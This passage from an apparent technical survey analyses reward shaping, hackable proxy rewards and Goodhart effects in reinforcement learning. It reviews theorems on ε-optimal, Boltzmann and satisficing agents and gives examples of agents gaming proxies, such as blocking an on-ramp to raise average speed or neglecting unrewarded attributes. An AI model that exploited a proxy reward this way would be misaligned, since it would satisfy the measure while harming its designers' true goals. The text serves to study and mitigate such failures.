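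If training instead cuts every run off after n steps, wherever the agent is, the leftover terms of two policies can differ by at most γⁿ times the spread of the potentials (the largest minus the smallest). A policy that is ε-optimal for the shaped n-step task therefore loses at most ε plus that amount on the unshaped task. With γ = 0.99, potentials between 0 and 9, and runs of 100 steps, the extra loss could be as large as 3.3. With runs of 1,000 steps, it is below 0.0004.

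An agent that plans only a few steps ahead is in a similar position, and none of the three relaxations describes it. In Klassen's row of positions, an agent that looks one step ahead sees a reward of −1 in both directions. With shaping, it sees +2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back, so it heads for the goal. If the potential of each state equals the best value attainable from it, the expected shaped reward of an action is minus its gap, and looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally. But a badly chosen potential can lead the same agent away from the goal, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because the agent doesn't respond to full returns.

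The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the speed of convergence can vary with the choice of potential. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) suggests that shaping doesn't help tabular agents that explore by occasionally acting at random. Its measure of how hard a task is for them to explore depends only on the returns of policies, and shaping leaves that measure unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this may seem surprising, given how well shaping has worked in practice. Where shaping does change the speed of learning, an agent trained with it and an agent trained for equally long without it can end up with different values of ε, even though the set of ε-optimal policies is the same for both.

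### Boltzmann and satisficing agents

In a given state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s). In the Boltzmann formula, this multiplies every term exp(v(a)/T) by the same factor, exp(−Φ(s)/T), which cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, if the potential is 7, actions worth 10, 9 and 2 become worth 3, 2 and −5, and the agent still picks each exactly as often as before. An agent that makes one Boltzmann choice among complete plans is also unaffected, because all its plans start in the same state.

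A satisficing agent with a threshold of 8 accepted the first two of these actions before shaping and accepts none afterwards. With a potential of −7, the values would become 17, 16 and 9, and the agent would accept all three actions, including the one originally worth only 2. To keep the agent's behaviour the same, the designer has to lower the threshold by Φ(s) in each state, so a single threshold doesn't work if the potentials differ between states. The exception is an agent that chooses a whole policy at the start, for which lowering the threshold once by E[Φ(s₀)] is enough.

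The guarantee no longer covers Boltzmann agents if the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Some designers use such potentials to give advice about actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 2, and the first has a potential of 5 while the others have 0. Their shaped values are 5, 9 and 2, so an agent that skips the correction prefers the second-best action.

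### Changing the scale

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return by c. This preserves the ranking of all policies, including which ones are optimal. But ε, the temperature and the threshold are in units of reward, so they must also be multiplied by c to have the same effect as before.

Suppose the designer in the safe-or-hack example divides the proxy by ten, so that the safe option earns 0.100 and the hack 0.099. The gap shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001. An ε-optimal agent with ε = 0.001 could hack at most 10% of the time before the change and can now hack every time. A Boltzmann agent at a temperature of 0.001 goes from hacking 0.005% of the time to 27%. Neither option now meets a satisficing agent's threshold of 0.9. Dividing ε, the temperature and the threshold by ten would restore the original behaviour, but the designer may not notice that the scale has changed,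 since contemporary training pipelines can include automatic reward normalisation, as Bahrpeyma notes.

### Preserving only the best action

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policies in a fixed environment. The designer may assign every state s any new value Ψ(s), and then choose rewards R₂ such that

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

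with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the others. The rule doesn't limit how far the other actions fall short, so their order and their gaps can change completely.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C. Under the true reward, A is worth 10, B is worth 9 and C is worth −10. Under an altered reward, A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and C is worth 9.99. A is still the only optimal action, so the change is allowed.

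| Agent | Chance of C, true reward | Chance of C, altered reward | True return when trained on the altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ε-optimal, ε = 0.01, most C possible | 0.05% | 100% | −10 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | about 1.5 in a billion | 49.7% | 0.05 |
| Satisficing, threshold 8, random choice | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The damage such a change can do depends on the ratio between the old and new gaps. Suppose that no action's gap under the true reward is more than κ times its gap under the altered one. Then a policy that is ε-optimal for the altered reward is κε-optimal for the true one. This bound is not from the paper, but it follows in one step from the performance-difference lemma, which weights the gaps by visit counts that don't depend on the reward. Potential shaping has κ = 1, and multiplying the reward by c gives κ = 1/c. In the example, κ is 20/0.01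 = 2,000, so an ε of 0.01 allows a true loss of 20, the difference between A and C. With finitely many states and actions, κ is always finite, so the true loss shrinks to zero with ε, but we can't infer the size of κ from the fact that the optimum is the same.

Changing the reward can also easily change which policy is optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that keeping individual rewards in the same order does not always prevent this. For example, a certain reward of 6 beats an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 5 on average. Squaring the rewards keeps them in order but makes the certain option worth 36 and the gamble worth 50 on average, so the gamble becomes the better choice.

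### What Boltzmann behaviour reveals about the reward

Far fewer changes to the reward preserve the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, at a fixed temperature, only potential shaping, redistribution over next states and combinations of the two leave the policy unchanged. Redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average for each state and action. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, the designer could give a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other instead of 1 in both.

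This is because a Boltzmann agent's choice probabilities determine its gaps. If it picks one action e times (about 2.7 times) as often as another, their values differ by exactly T. Two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann policy therefore have the same gap Δ(s,a) for every action. The expected reward of an action equals V*(s) − Δ(s,a) − γE[V*(s′)], so the two expected rewards can differ only in their V* terms. If Φ is the first reward's V* minus the second's, then the second expected reward minus the first is γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

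Redistribution is harmless to all three kinds of imperfect agent as long as the environment stays the same, because it leaves every expected return unchanged. But if the probabilities in the example shift to 90% and 10%, the action's average reward rises from 1 to 1.8. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a suitable redistribution in the first can produce any expected reward in the second. Potential shaping doesn't have this weakness, because the telescoping argument works for any transition rule.

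These results matter for inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. A demonstrator who always picks A gives no evidence about whether C is worth −10 or 9.99. A system could therefore learn the altered reward from perfect demonstrations, and an agent that then optimised it slightly imperfectly could choose C. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator are more informative because the mistakes reveal the gaps in reward between options. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that an algorithm that models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational is guaranteed to learn a reward that ranks policies correctly, provided the model is right. If only the assumed temperature is wrong, by a factor of c, every inferred gap is wrong by the same factor, which changes only the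 reward's scale. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues caution that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

They also suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies, not just the best ones, because training often doesn't reach the optimum. This is good advice, but when the agent is imperfect, the designer needs slightly more than the ranking. Two rewards that rank all policies alike in a given environment can still differ in scale, and the designer has to know the scale to judge whether an ε of 0.001 is small.

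## The theorem that almost every proxy reward can be hacked

A designer who can't preserve the whole ranking of policies might accept a proxy that treats some unequal policies as ties, or separates some that are really tied, as long as it never puts two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for agents that can randomise, almost no such proxies exist except those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

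They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

We call such a pair of policies a reversal. If the set contains no reversal, the rewards are unhackable. If R₁ is the proxy, an agent that moves from π to π′ raises its proxy return and lowers its true return. The definition from Skalse and colleagues depends only on whether such a move exists, not on the route that training takes.

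Two kinds of reward pairs are unhackable but uninteresting. In the first, one reward is trivial on the set of policies, meaning that every policy in the set has the same return under it, so it can't rank two policies in the opposite order from the other reward. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent on the set, meaning that they put its policies in the same order. The question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

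### Why two different rewards disagree somewhere

In the household robot example, the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1, 1], and the proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the attic and bedroom has a return of 2 under both rewards. A robot that cleans all three rooms with probability 5/6, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a proxy return of 1.67 and a true return of 2.5. The two policies are a reversal because the first has the higher proxy return and the second has the higher true return.

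The same trick works in general. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy lies 100% of the way from worst to best under the first reward but 67% of the way under the second. Now choose the best policy with a probability between 67% and 100%, and the worst policy otherwise. This mixture is worse than the third policy under the first reward but better under the second, which is a reversal. To avoid such reversals, every policy must lie equally far from worst to best under both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

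However, this argument only works for an agent that tosses a coin once and remembers the result. In a hallway, choosing left or right at the start and sticking with it is different from choosing afresh at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for stationary policies, which can't remember the toss. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent.

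The proof relies on return being linear in the visit counts. For any policy in the open set, the visit counts that give the same return under R₁ form a flat surface through that policy's visit counts, and so do those that give the same return under R₂. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the neighbourhood into four wedges. In one wedge, the return is higher than the starting policy's under R₁ and lower under R₂. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts into any wedge, so that wedge contains a policy that forms a reversal with the starting one. If the rewards are unhackable, the surfaces must therefore be the same. The two returns must also rise in the same direction, since otherwise any two policies with unequal returns would form a reversal. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so this agreement extends to all policies.

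For an agent that can choose any stationary policy, the only safe non-trivial proxies in this sense are those whose return is a positive multiple of the true return plus a constant. Potential shaping and rescaling therefore produce safe proxies, but leaving the kitchen out of the reward does not.

### The jump at ε = 0

Corollary 2 in Skalse and colleagues shows that Theorem 1 still applies when only ε-optimal policies are considered, for every ε above zero. A designer therefore can't avoid the theorem by ignoring reversals among bad policies, even if a good learning algorithm would never produce those policies. The theorem applies because the set of ε-optimal policies contains an open set. If an optimal policy is changed to take a random action with a small enough probability in every state, the new policy and all the policies close to it are less than ε worse than optimal. The corollary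 also covers nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

At ε = 0 the conclusion is the opposite. All exactly optimal policies have the same proxy return, so none ranks above another on the proxy and no reversal can exist. This is true of every proxy, even the true reward multiplied by −1, whose optimal policies are the worst possible under the true reward. We therefore can't judge whether a proxy is good from the fact that it is unhackable at exact optimality.

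With the proxy [1, 1, 0], an exactly optimal robot always cleans the attic and bedroom, and may clean the kitchen with any probability. Its proxy return is 2 and its true return lies anywhere from 2 to 3. Now allow the robot to lose 0.01 of proxy return:

| Policy (chance of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0] | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| [0.99, 1, 1] | 1.99 | 2.99 |

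The top policy is better on the proxy but worse on the true reward. The two rewards still rank the policies in opposite orders if we replace 0.99 with 1 − ε, for any ε between 0 and 1.

The absence of reversals thus depends on exact optimality. The lowest true return of any ε-optimal robot is 2 − ε, so allowing ε = 0.01 lowers the worst case only from 2 to 1.99, yet it changes the verdict from unhackable to hackable. Even an exactly optimal robot could lose up to 1 in true return by neglecting the kitchen, but the definition does not count this loss because the policies are tied on the proxy.

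### Agents that can't randomise

If the robot can't randomise, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. Whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it does so by at least 1, and the kitchen can offset at most 1 of that lead on the true reward. The two sets can therefore tie on the true reward, but their order can't reverse.

Leaving out detail can also be safe for such a robot. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2]. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 on the proxy and 2.5 on the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 3 on the true reward.

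Theorem 2 in the same paper generalises the safe cases. It states that for any finite set of policies and any reward R₁, some non-trivial R₂ is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every strict preference between two policies. Each preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. Stopping at the first tie therefore gives a reward that ties some policies R₁ ranked differently, without reversing any preference.

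*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this proof also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, a single number determines how any reward ranks the policies, so every tie appears at the same moment and the reward at that moment is trivial. This happens with the machine that either works or idles, because it has two deterministic policies and two points always lie on a line. Any non-trivial reward ranks either working or idling higher, so two such rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The paper describes the omission as a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact, and most environments of interest satisfy the condition.

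Skalse and colleagues also study simplifications, which are proxies that may tie policies the true reward ranks differently but must keep the true reward's ties. These are harder to find. For example, in one environment with two states and two actions, any reward that ties three of the four deterministic policies also ties the fourth.

Being close to optimal can help if the agent is deterministic. In the example where the kitchen is worth 3, the best proxy return is 3, and cleaning only the kitchen falls short of it by 2. A deterministic robot within 1 of the best must clean at least two rooms, and no two of its remaining options form a reversal. This is consistent with Corollary 2, because a finite set of policies contains no open set. But the agent must be exactly deterministic. Theorem 1 applies again if it takes its chosen action 99.9% of the time and may distribute the remaining 0.1%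 freely.

### Satisficing and Boltzmann agents

Suppose a satisficing agent accepts any policy whose proxy return J exceeds a threshold t. These are the policies that fall short of the maximum proxy return by less than max J − t, so the argument for Corollary 2 applies to them if t is below that maximum.

The result changes slightly if the agent makes a single choice and applies the threshold to each option. It then never takes an option below the threshold, so we can delete those options and apply Theorem 1 to the rest. If two options remain, the proxy and the true reward may rank them the same way. If three or more remain, then to be unhackable the proxy has to rank every possible mixture of them as the true reward does, which it will rarely do.

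Boltzmann agents are an exception. With a given proxy and temperature, a Boltzmann agent has only one policy, so there is nothing to compare. Varying the temperature traces out a curve in the space of policies. A curve contains no open set unless the whole space is one-dimensional, as it is with one state and two actions, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. (This argument and the two examples that follow are not from the paper.)

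A proxy that is hackable in general can be unhackable along this curve. Suppose the robot makes a Boltzmann choice among the eight possible sets of rooms, using the proxy [1, 1, 0]. It cleans the kitchen half the time at any temperature, and cleans the attic and bedroom each with a probability p that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the temperature falls. Its proxy return is 2p and its true return is 2p + 0.5, so the two always rise together.

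Other proxies do produce reversals. Suppose three options have proxy values of 0, 9 and 10 and true values of 0, 9 and 0. Lowering the temperature from 10 to 1 raises the expected proxy value from 7.98 to 9.73 and lowers the expected true value from 3.58 to 2.42. For a single choice, as 1/T rises, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and true values under the agent's current choice probabilities. Slightly more optimisation therefore raises the expected true value when that covariance is positive and lowers it when the covariance is negative.

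This exception also fails if the agent's choice probabilities can differ slightly from the Boltzmann formula in any direction. The curve then widens into a set that contains an open set, so Theorem 1 applies again.

### How large the reversals are

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it treats a low proxy return with a high true return the same as the opposite. A complex behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as one of the two behaviours in a reversal, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They worry more about simple behaviours with low proxy and high true returns, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true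 return.

They suggest two ways to relax the definition. The first is to count a reversal only if the two true returns differ by more than a set margin. The second is to measure how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which requires assumptions about which policies training is likely to reach.

The margin matters near the optimum. With the proxy [1, 1, 1] and a true reward of [1, 1.5, 3], the only optimal policy cleans every room. An ε-optimal robot may skip cleaning worth up to ε on the proxy, which lowers its true return by one to three times as much. Reversals exist for every positive ε, but the true returns of the two policies in each reversal differ by less than 2ε, or 0.02 when ε = 0.01. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], by contrast, the difference can come arbitrarily close to 1 for every positive ε.

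The cases differ in whether the policies that tie for best on the proxy also tie on the true reward. If they do, a bound like the one for W(ε) applies in both directions, and the largest reversal among ε-optimal policies shrinks in proportion to ε. If they don't, we can take the best and worst of them on the true reward and change the better one so that its proxy return falls slightly, which gives a reversal almost as large as the difference in their true returns, however small ε is. (This argument isn't in the paper either.) A proxy that gives something the wrong weight is therefore less of a problem for a nearly optimal agent than a proxy that ignores it, unless the weights are so far off that the constant of proportionality is huge.

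Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first claim but not the second, because a hackable proxy may allow only reversals too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Planning with a wrong model of the world

An agent can also go wrong because its model of the environment is inaccurate. Many systems plan or train inside a learned world model, which predicts the next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two such models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. This is the same as the definition of hackability, except that the transition rules differ instead of the rewards.

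The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over directly, because return isn't linear in the transition rule. The paper instead uses the fact that, in a finite environment, return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the two returns rise fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, which gives a reversal. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, the returns must rank all policies alike. The result covers any two returns of this form, so it includes Theorem 1 as a special case. It also applies to ε-optimal policies for every ε above zero.

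Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models. The paper constructs a case with three policies. Whatever the transitions, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third's return is strictly between theirs. Every transition rule therefore ranks the policies the same way, so no model is unexploitable without being equivalent.

The paper therefore turns to the size of the disagreement. It calls two models ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is in opposite orders and the difference exceeds ε under both models. This ε measures a disagreement between models and not an agent's distance from the optimum, so call it m instead. Let d be the model error, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event one step ahead (the total variation distance). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no disagreement exceeds m as long as the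 effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ × [(1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/d)].

The paper calls H the safe horizon. The proof starts from a known result that limits how much any policy's return can differ between the models. With h = 1/(1 − γ), the limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d).

Suppose π beats π′ by more than m under one model and loses to it by more than m under the other. The two differences then add up to more than 2m. Their sum also equals the change in π's return between the models plus the change in π′'s return. Each of these changes is at most B, so m is less than B. Setting B equal to m and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

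With a model error of 1%, B is about 0.83 when γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, and about 50 when γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100. Ruling out disagreements larger than 0.1 requires a horizon of at most 3.7, which means a γ of about 0.73. The paper shows with a two-state example that the bound is tight, so improving these figures would require further assumptions. The bound holds for every policy, so it applies to badly trained agents as well as optimal ones.

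The same addition gives a bound for reward hacking, though the paper doesn't state it. If the proxy and true rewards differ by at most c for every state and action, each policy's two returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ). When the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies therefore can't exceed c/(1 − γ) on both rewards. In the kitchen example, adding a constant 0.5 to the proxy return brings the two returns within 0.5 of each other for every set of rooms. The policies [1, 1, 0] and [0.5, 1, 1] reach the limit, with a gap of 0.5 on each reward.

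Counting a reversal only when both differences are large can understate harm near the optimum. Two ε-optimal policies never differ by more than ε on the proxy, so no reversal between them can exceed ε on both rewards. The reversal between [1, 1, 0] and [0.99, 1, 1] would count as a disagreement of 0.01, though the owner loses 0.99 in true reward. If the proxy and true reward are in different units, the designer also has to choose their relative scale before comparing the two differences. The margin that Skalse and colleagues propose, which depends only on the true return, is more informative for judging harm.

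### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

A uniform limit on the difference between proxy and true reward is often unrealistic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that in many real cases of reward hacking the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They also consider the standard of Skalse and colleagues too restrictive, since it accepts only rescaled versions of the true reward. A definition of reward hacking still needs some standard for what counts as a proxy, because maximising the true reward multiplied by −1 leads to terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking a reasonable proxy.

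Their solution is to define both proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or a model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves.

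One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that maximises average speed, however, can learn to block the on-ramp so that other cars can't join the highway. Laidlaw and colleagues report the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, in a gridworld, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The correlation held under the base policy, broke down under optimisation, and left the agent with a lower true return than the base policy. (They also use the correlation to derive a guarantee for agents that stay close to the base policy.)

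Conclusions under this definition can still hold when the agent makes small errors. With the earlier proxy [1, 1, 1] and true reward [1, 1.5, 3], and a base policy that cleans each room independently with probability 1/2, the correlation is about 0.91. The base policy has a true return of 2.75, and the optimal policy for the proxy has 5.5. An ε-optimal robot's true return is at most 3ε below 5.5, so the robot still does better than the base policy for any ε up to about 0.91. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the same pair is hackable for every positive ε.

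If the optimal policy only equals the reference policy, there is no such margin. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) provide an example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method trains an agent on a proxy written by a person, collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and a reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. It then repeats these steps with the corrected reward. They prove that once the optimal policy for the corrected reward stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof assumes, among other things, noiseless preferences that cover every behaviour either policy can produce.

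They conclude from this that the corrected reward is unhackable under both definitions. But they apply Skalse and colleagues' definition to a set containing only the trained policy and the reference policy, so this conclusion adds little to the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is exactly optimal for the corrected reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note training doesn't guarantee. The corrected reward has to match the preferences only on which behaviour is better, not on how much better. Suppose the corrected reward is the proxy from the original safe-or-hack example, which orders the two options correctly, and the reference policy always takes the safe option. An exactly optimal agent then does as well as the reference policy, but a slightly suboptimal one can fall short of it by 1,100ε. So the guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the reference policy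 can fail for any positive ε, although the shortfall shrinks to zero as ε does.

In the experiments, which simulated the human preferences, the agents beat the reference policy in all four environments. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, but the guarantee then means only that the agent does no worse than a random one. When new agents were trained on the corrected rewards for longer than in the method itself, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments. It eventually deteriorated in the glucose environment, where the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient.

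## What happens to the true reward as optimisation of a proxy increases

Almost every proxy forms a hackable pair with the true reward, but this does harm only if training moves the agent from the better policy to the worse one. Many researchers expect that as an agent gets better at the proxy, its true return will rise for a while and then fall. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If the pattern always held, an agent that stopped short of the proxy's optimum would be safer than one that reached it.

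### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy that rewards only some attributes of the world, although the designer's utility increases with all of them. Limited resources prevent the agent from raising every attribute at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent gradually changes the world to maximise the proxy.

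If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its floor, the lowest value it can take. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards. How much harm this does depends on the floors and on the utility function. The main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given u, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

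Diminishing returns can make true utility keep falling as an agent optimises a proxy. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 0, and the proxy rewards only x. If utility is x + y, the agent can trade y for x one for one indefinitely without lowering utility, but if utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each further unit of y it gives up lowers utility by more than the last. Moving from (0, 0) to (5, −5) lowers utility from −2 to about −148, and further trades lower it more.

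The theorem describes full optimisation, but its proof also covers agents that fall slightly short. The proof shows that some feasible state has a proxy value above the highest value that any state with utility of at least u can have. Once the agent's proxy value passes that threshold, utility is below u, whether or not the agent reaches the maximum. In the terms of the earlier test, this conclusion has a positive gap, so it doesn't depend on exact optimality.

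The gap can be small, though. In an example from the paper, a recommendation system has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, while the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't fall below zero (these numbers are not from the paper).

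| State | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% below the proxy maximum | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility is certain to end up lower than at the start only if the agent comes within 1% of the maximum proxy value. An agent that stops at a proxy value of 13 could still leave the designer better off.

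The agent could also leave the designer much worse off if it wastes resources while increasing the proxy. For example, it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the proxy would still increase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent may behave like this, the best outcome a designer can guarantee is no gain, by switching the agent off at once.

A better result holds for an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only if the proxy benefits fully from the resources this frees. If the designer also builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resource), any increase in the proxy raises utility, as long as the agent stays close enough to the starting state. In the example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). Revenue starts with a sensitivity of 1/2 and diversity with 1/14, so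 revenue belongs in the proxy. The sensitivities become equal when every attribute is 5, where utility peaks. A designer who updates the proxy often enough for the speed of the agent can take many steps in a row that each raise utility.

So partial optimisation helps if the agent falls short in the right way. Knowing that it is ε-optimal isn't enough.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

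*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically how optimising a proxy affects the true reward, without assuming that the proxy omits anything. The achievable visit counts form a polytope, and each reward function is a vector pointing in the direction in which its return increases. Because the polytope is flat in some dimensions, the paper projects the proxy and true reward vectors onto the space the polytope occupies before measuring the angle between them. This projection removes any potential shaping. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies alike. If it is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true return.

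Steepest ascent moves the visit counts in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the projected proxy. When the path hits a face of the polytope, the visit count of some action has reached zero and can't fall further, so the path bends and continues along the face. The path can bend many times before it reaches the optimum, and after each bend the new direction may lower the true return. According to the paper, most training algorithms probably follow roughly this kind of path, although it doesn't prove that they do.

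Take the three options from the previous section, with proxy values of 0, 9 and 10 and true values of 0, 9 and 0. The angle between these rewards is about 65°. An agent that starts by choosing at random and follows steepest ascent goes through these points:

| Point on the path | Chance of each option | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.33 | 3.00 |
| Bend | 0, 0.47, 0.53 | 9.53 | 4.26 |
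| End | 0, 0, 1 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

At first the agent improves its return under both rewards by giving up the worthless first option. After the bend, it can improve its proxy return only by replacing the second option with the third.

The proxy return rises by 7.79 per unit of distance before the bend and by 0.71 after it. The paper proves that this slope never increases along a path of steepest ascent. Later segments therefore run at a wider angle to the proxy, which makes it easier for the true return to fall. The true return can fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that face. The second angle is only 5.2° here, so most imperfect proxies meet this condition. But a large angle between the rewards doesn't guarantee a fall. If the true values were 0, 0 and 9, the angle would be 55° and the true return would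 rise throughout, from 3 to 4.74 to 9.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the worst-case true return W(ε) can only get worse as ε grows. The agent at the bend is 0.47 short of the best proxy return and does better on the true reward than the optimal agent, but it is only one of the policies with that shortfall. W(ε) covers all of them, including those that steepest ascent doesn't reach. For example, an agent that takes the third option 95% of the time and the first option otherwise has almost exactly the same proxy return as the agent at the bend, but a true return of zero.

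### How often the true return falls

The paper also measures how common such falls are in small simulated environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and environments with random transition rules. In each environment, it draws two random reward functions, treats one as the true reward, and blends the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. It then calculates a policy for each proxy at many levels of optimisation pressure.

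It does this in two ways. The first uses the Boltzmann policy at temperature α. The second finds the best policy for the reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy of the agent's choice in each state. In both cases the pressure is e^(−α), which approaches 1 as α shrinks to zero.

In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true return was lower at full pressure than at some lower pressure. This counts drops of any size, and in follow-up runs on random environments the average drop was mostly around 1% to 3% of the difference between the best and worst true returns. The 19.3% leaves out proxies whose true return levels off far below the best achievable without falling. It also depends on how the paper generated its rewards. Many of the blended proxies are close to the true reward by construction, and nobody designed them the way an engineer would design a real proxy. The figure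 is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a real proxy will fail.

Optimisation pressure does not correspond directly to the amount of training. The policies came from an almost exact calculation, and the agents fell short of optimal only because the formulas made their choices partly random.

The follow-up runs suggest when imperfect agents are at risk. The true return dropped more for proxies further from the true reward, and less for short-sighted agents (low γ). The number of states made no detectable difference. The true return usually peaked late. On the fitted line, the peak for the closest proxies is at a pressure of 0.99, the highest in those runs, and it is about 0.1 lower for each additional radian between the proxy and the true reward. A pressure of 0.9 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.1, so a moderately random agent would often have avoided the drop in these environments.

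### Stopping before the fall

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the paper can say when to stop. Consider a step from one policy to another, and define its slope as the gain in proxy return divided by the distance between the two sets of visit counts. Some true reward within θ of the proxy gets worse on this step exactly when

slope < sin(θ) × |R|,

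where |R| is the length of the projected proxy. The slope divided by |R| is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. A true reward can lie up to θ further away from the step than the proxy does. If the two angles add up to more than 90°, that reward falls.

Corollary 1 tells the designer to stop at the first policy whose next step satisfies this inequality. Up to that point, no true reward within θ has fallen on any step. If the slope never increases along the path, as with steepest ascent, the rule also picks the policy with the best worst-case true return on the path, taken over all true rewards of a given size within θ. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round and would stop on steep steps instead of shallow ones.)

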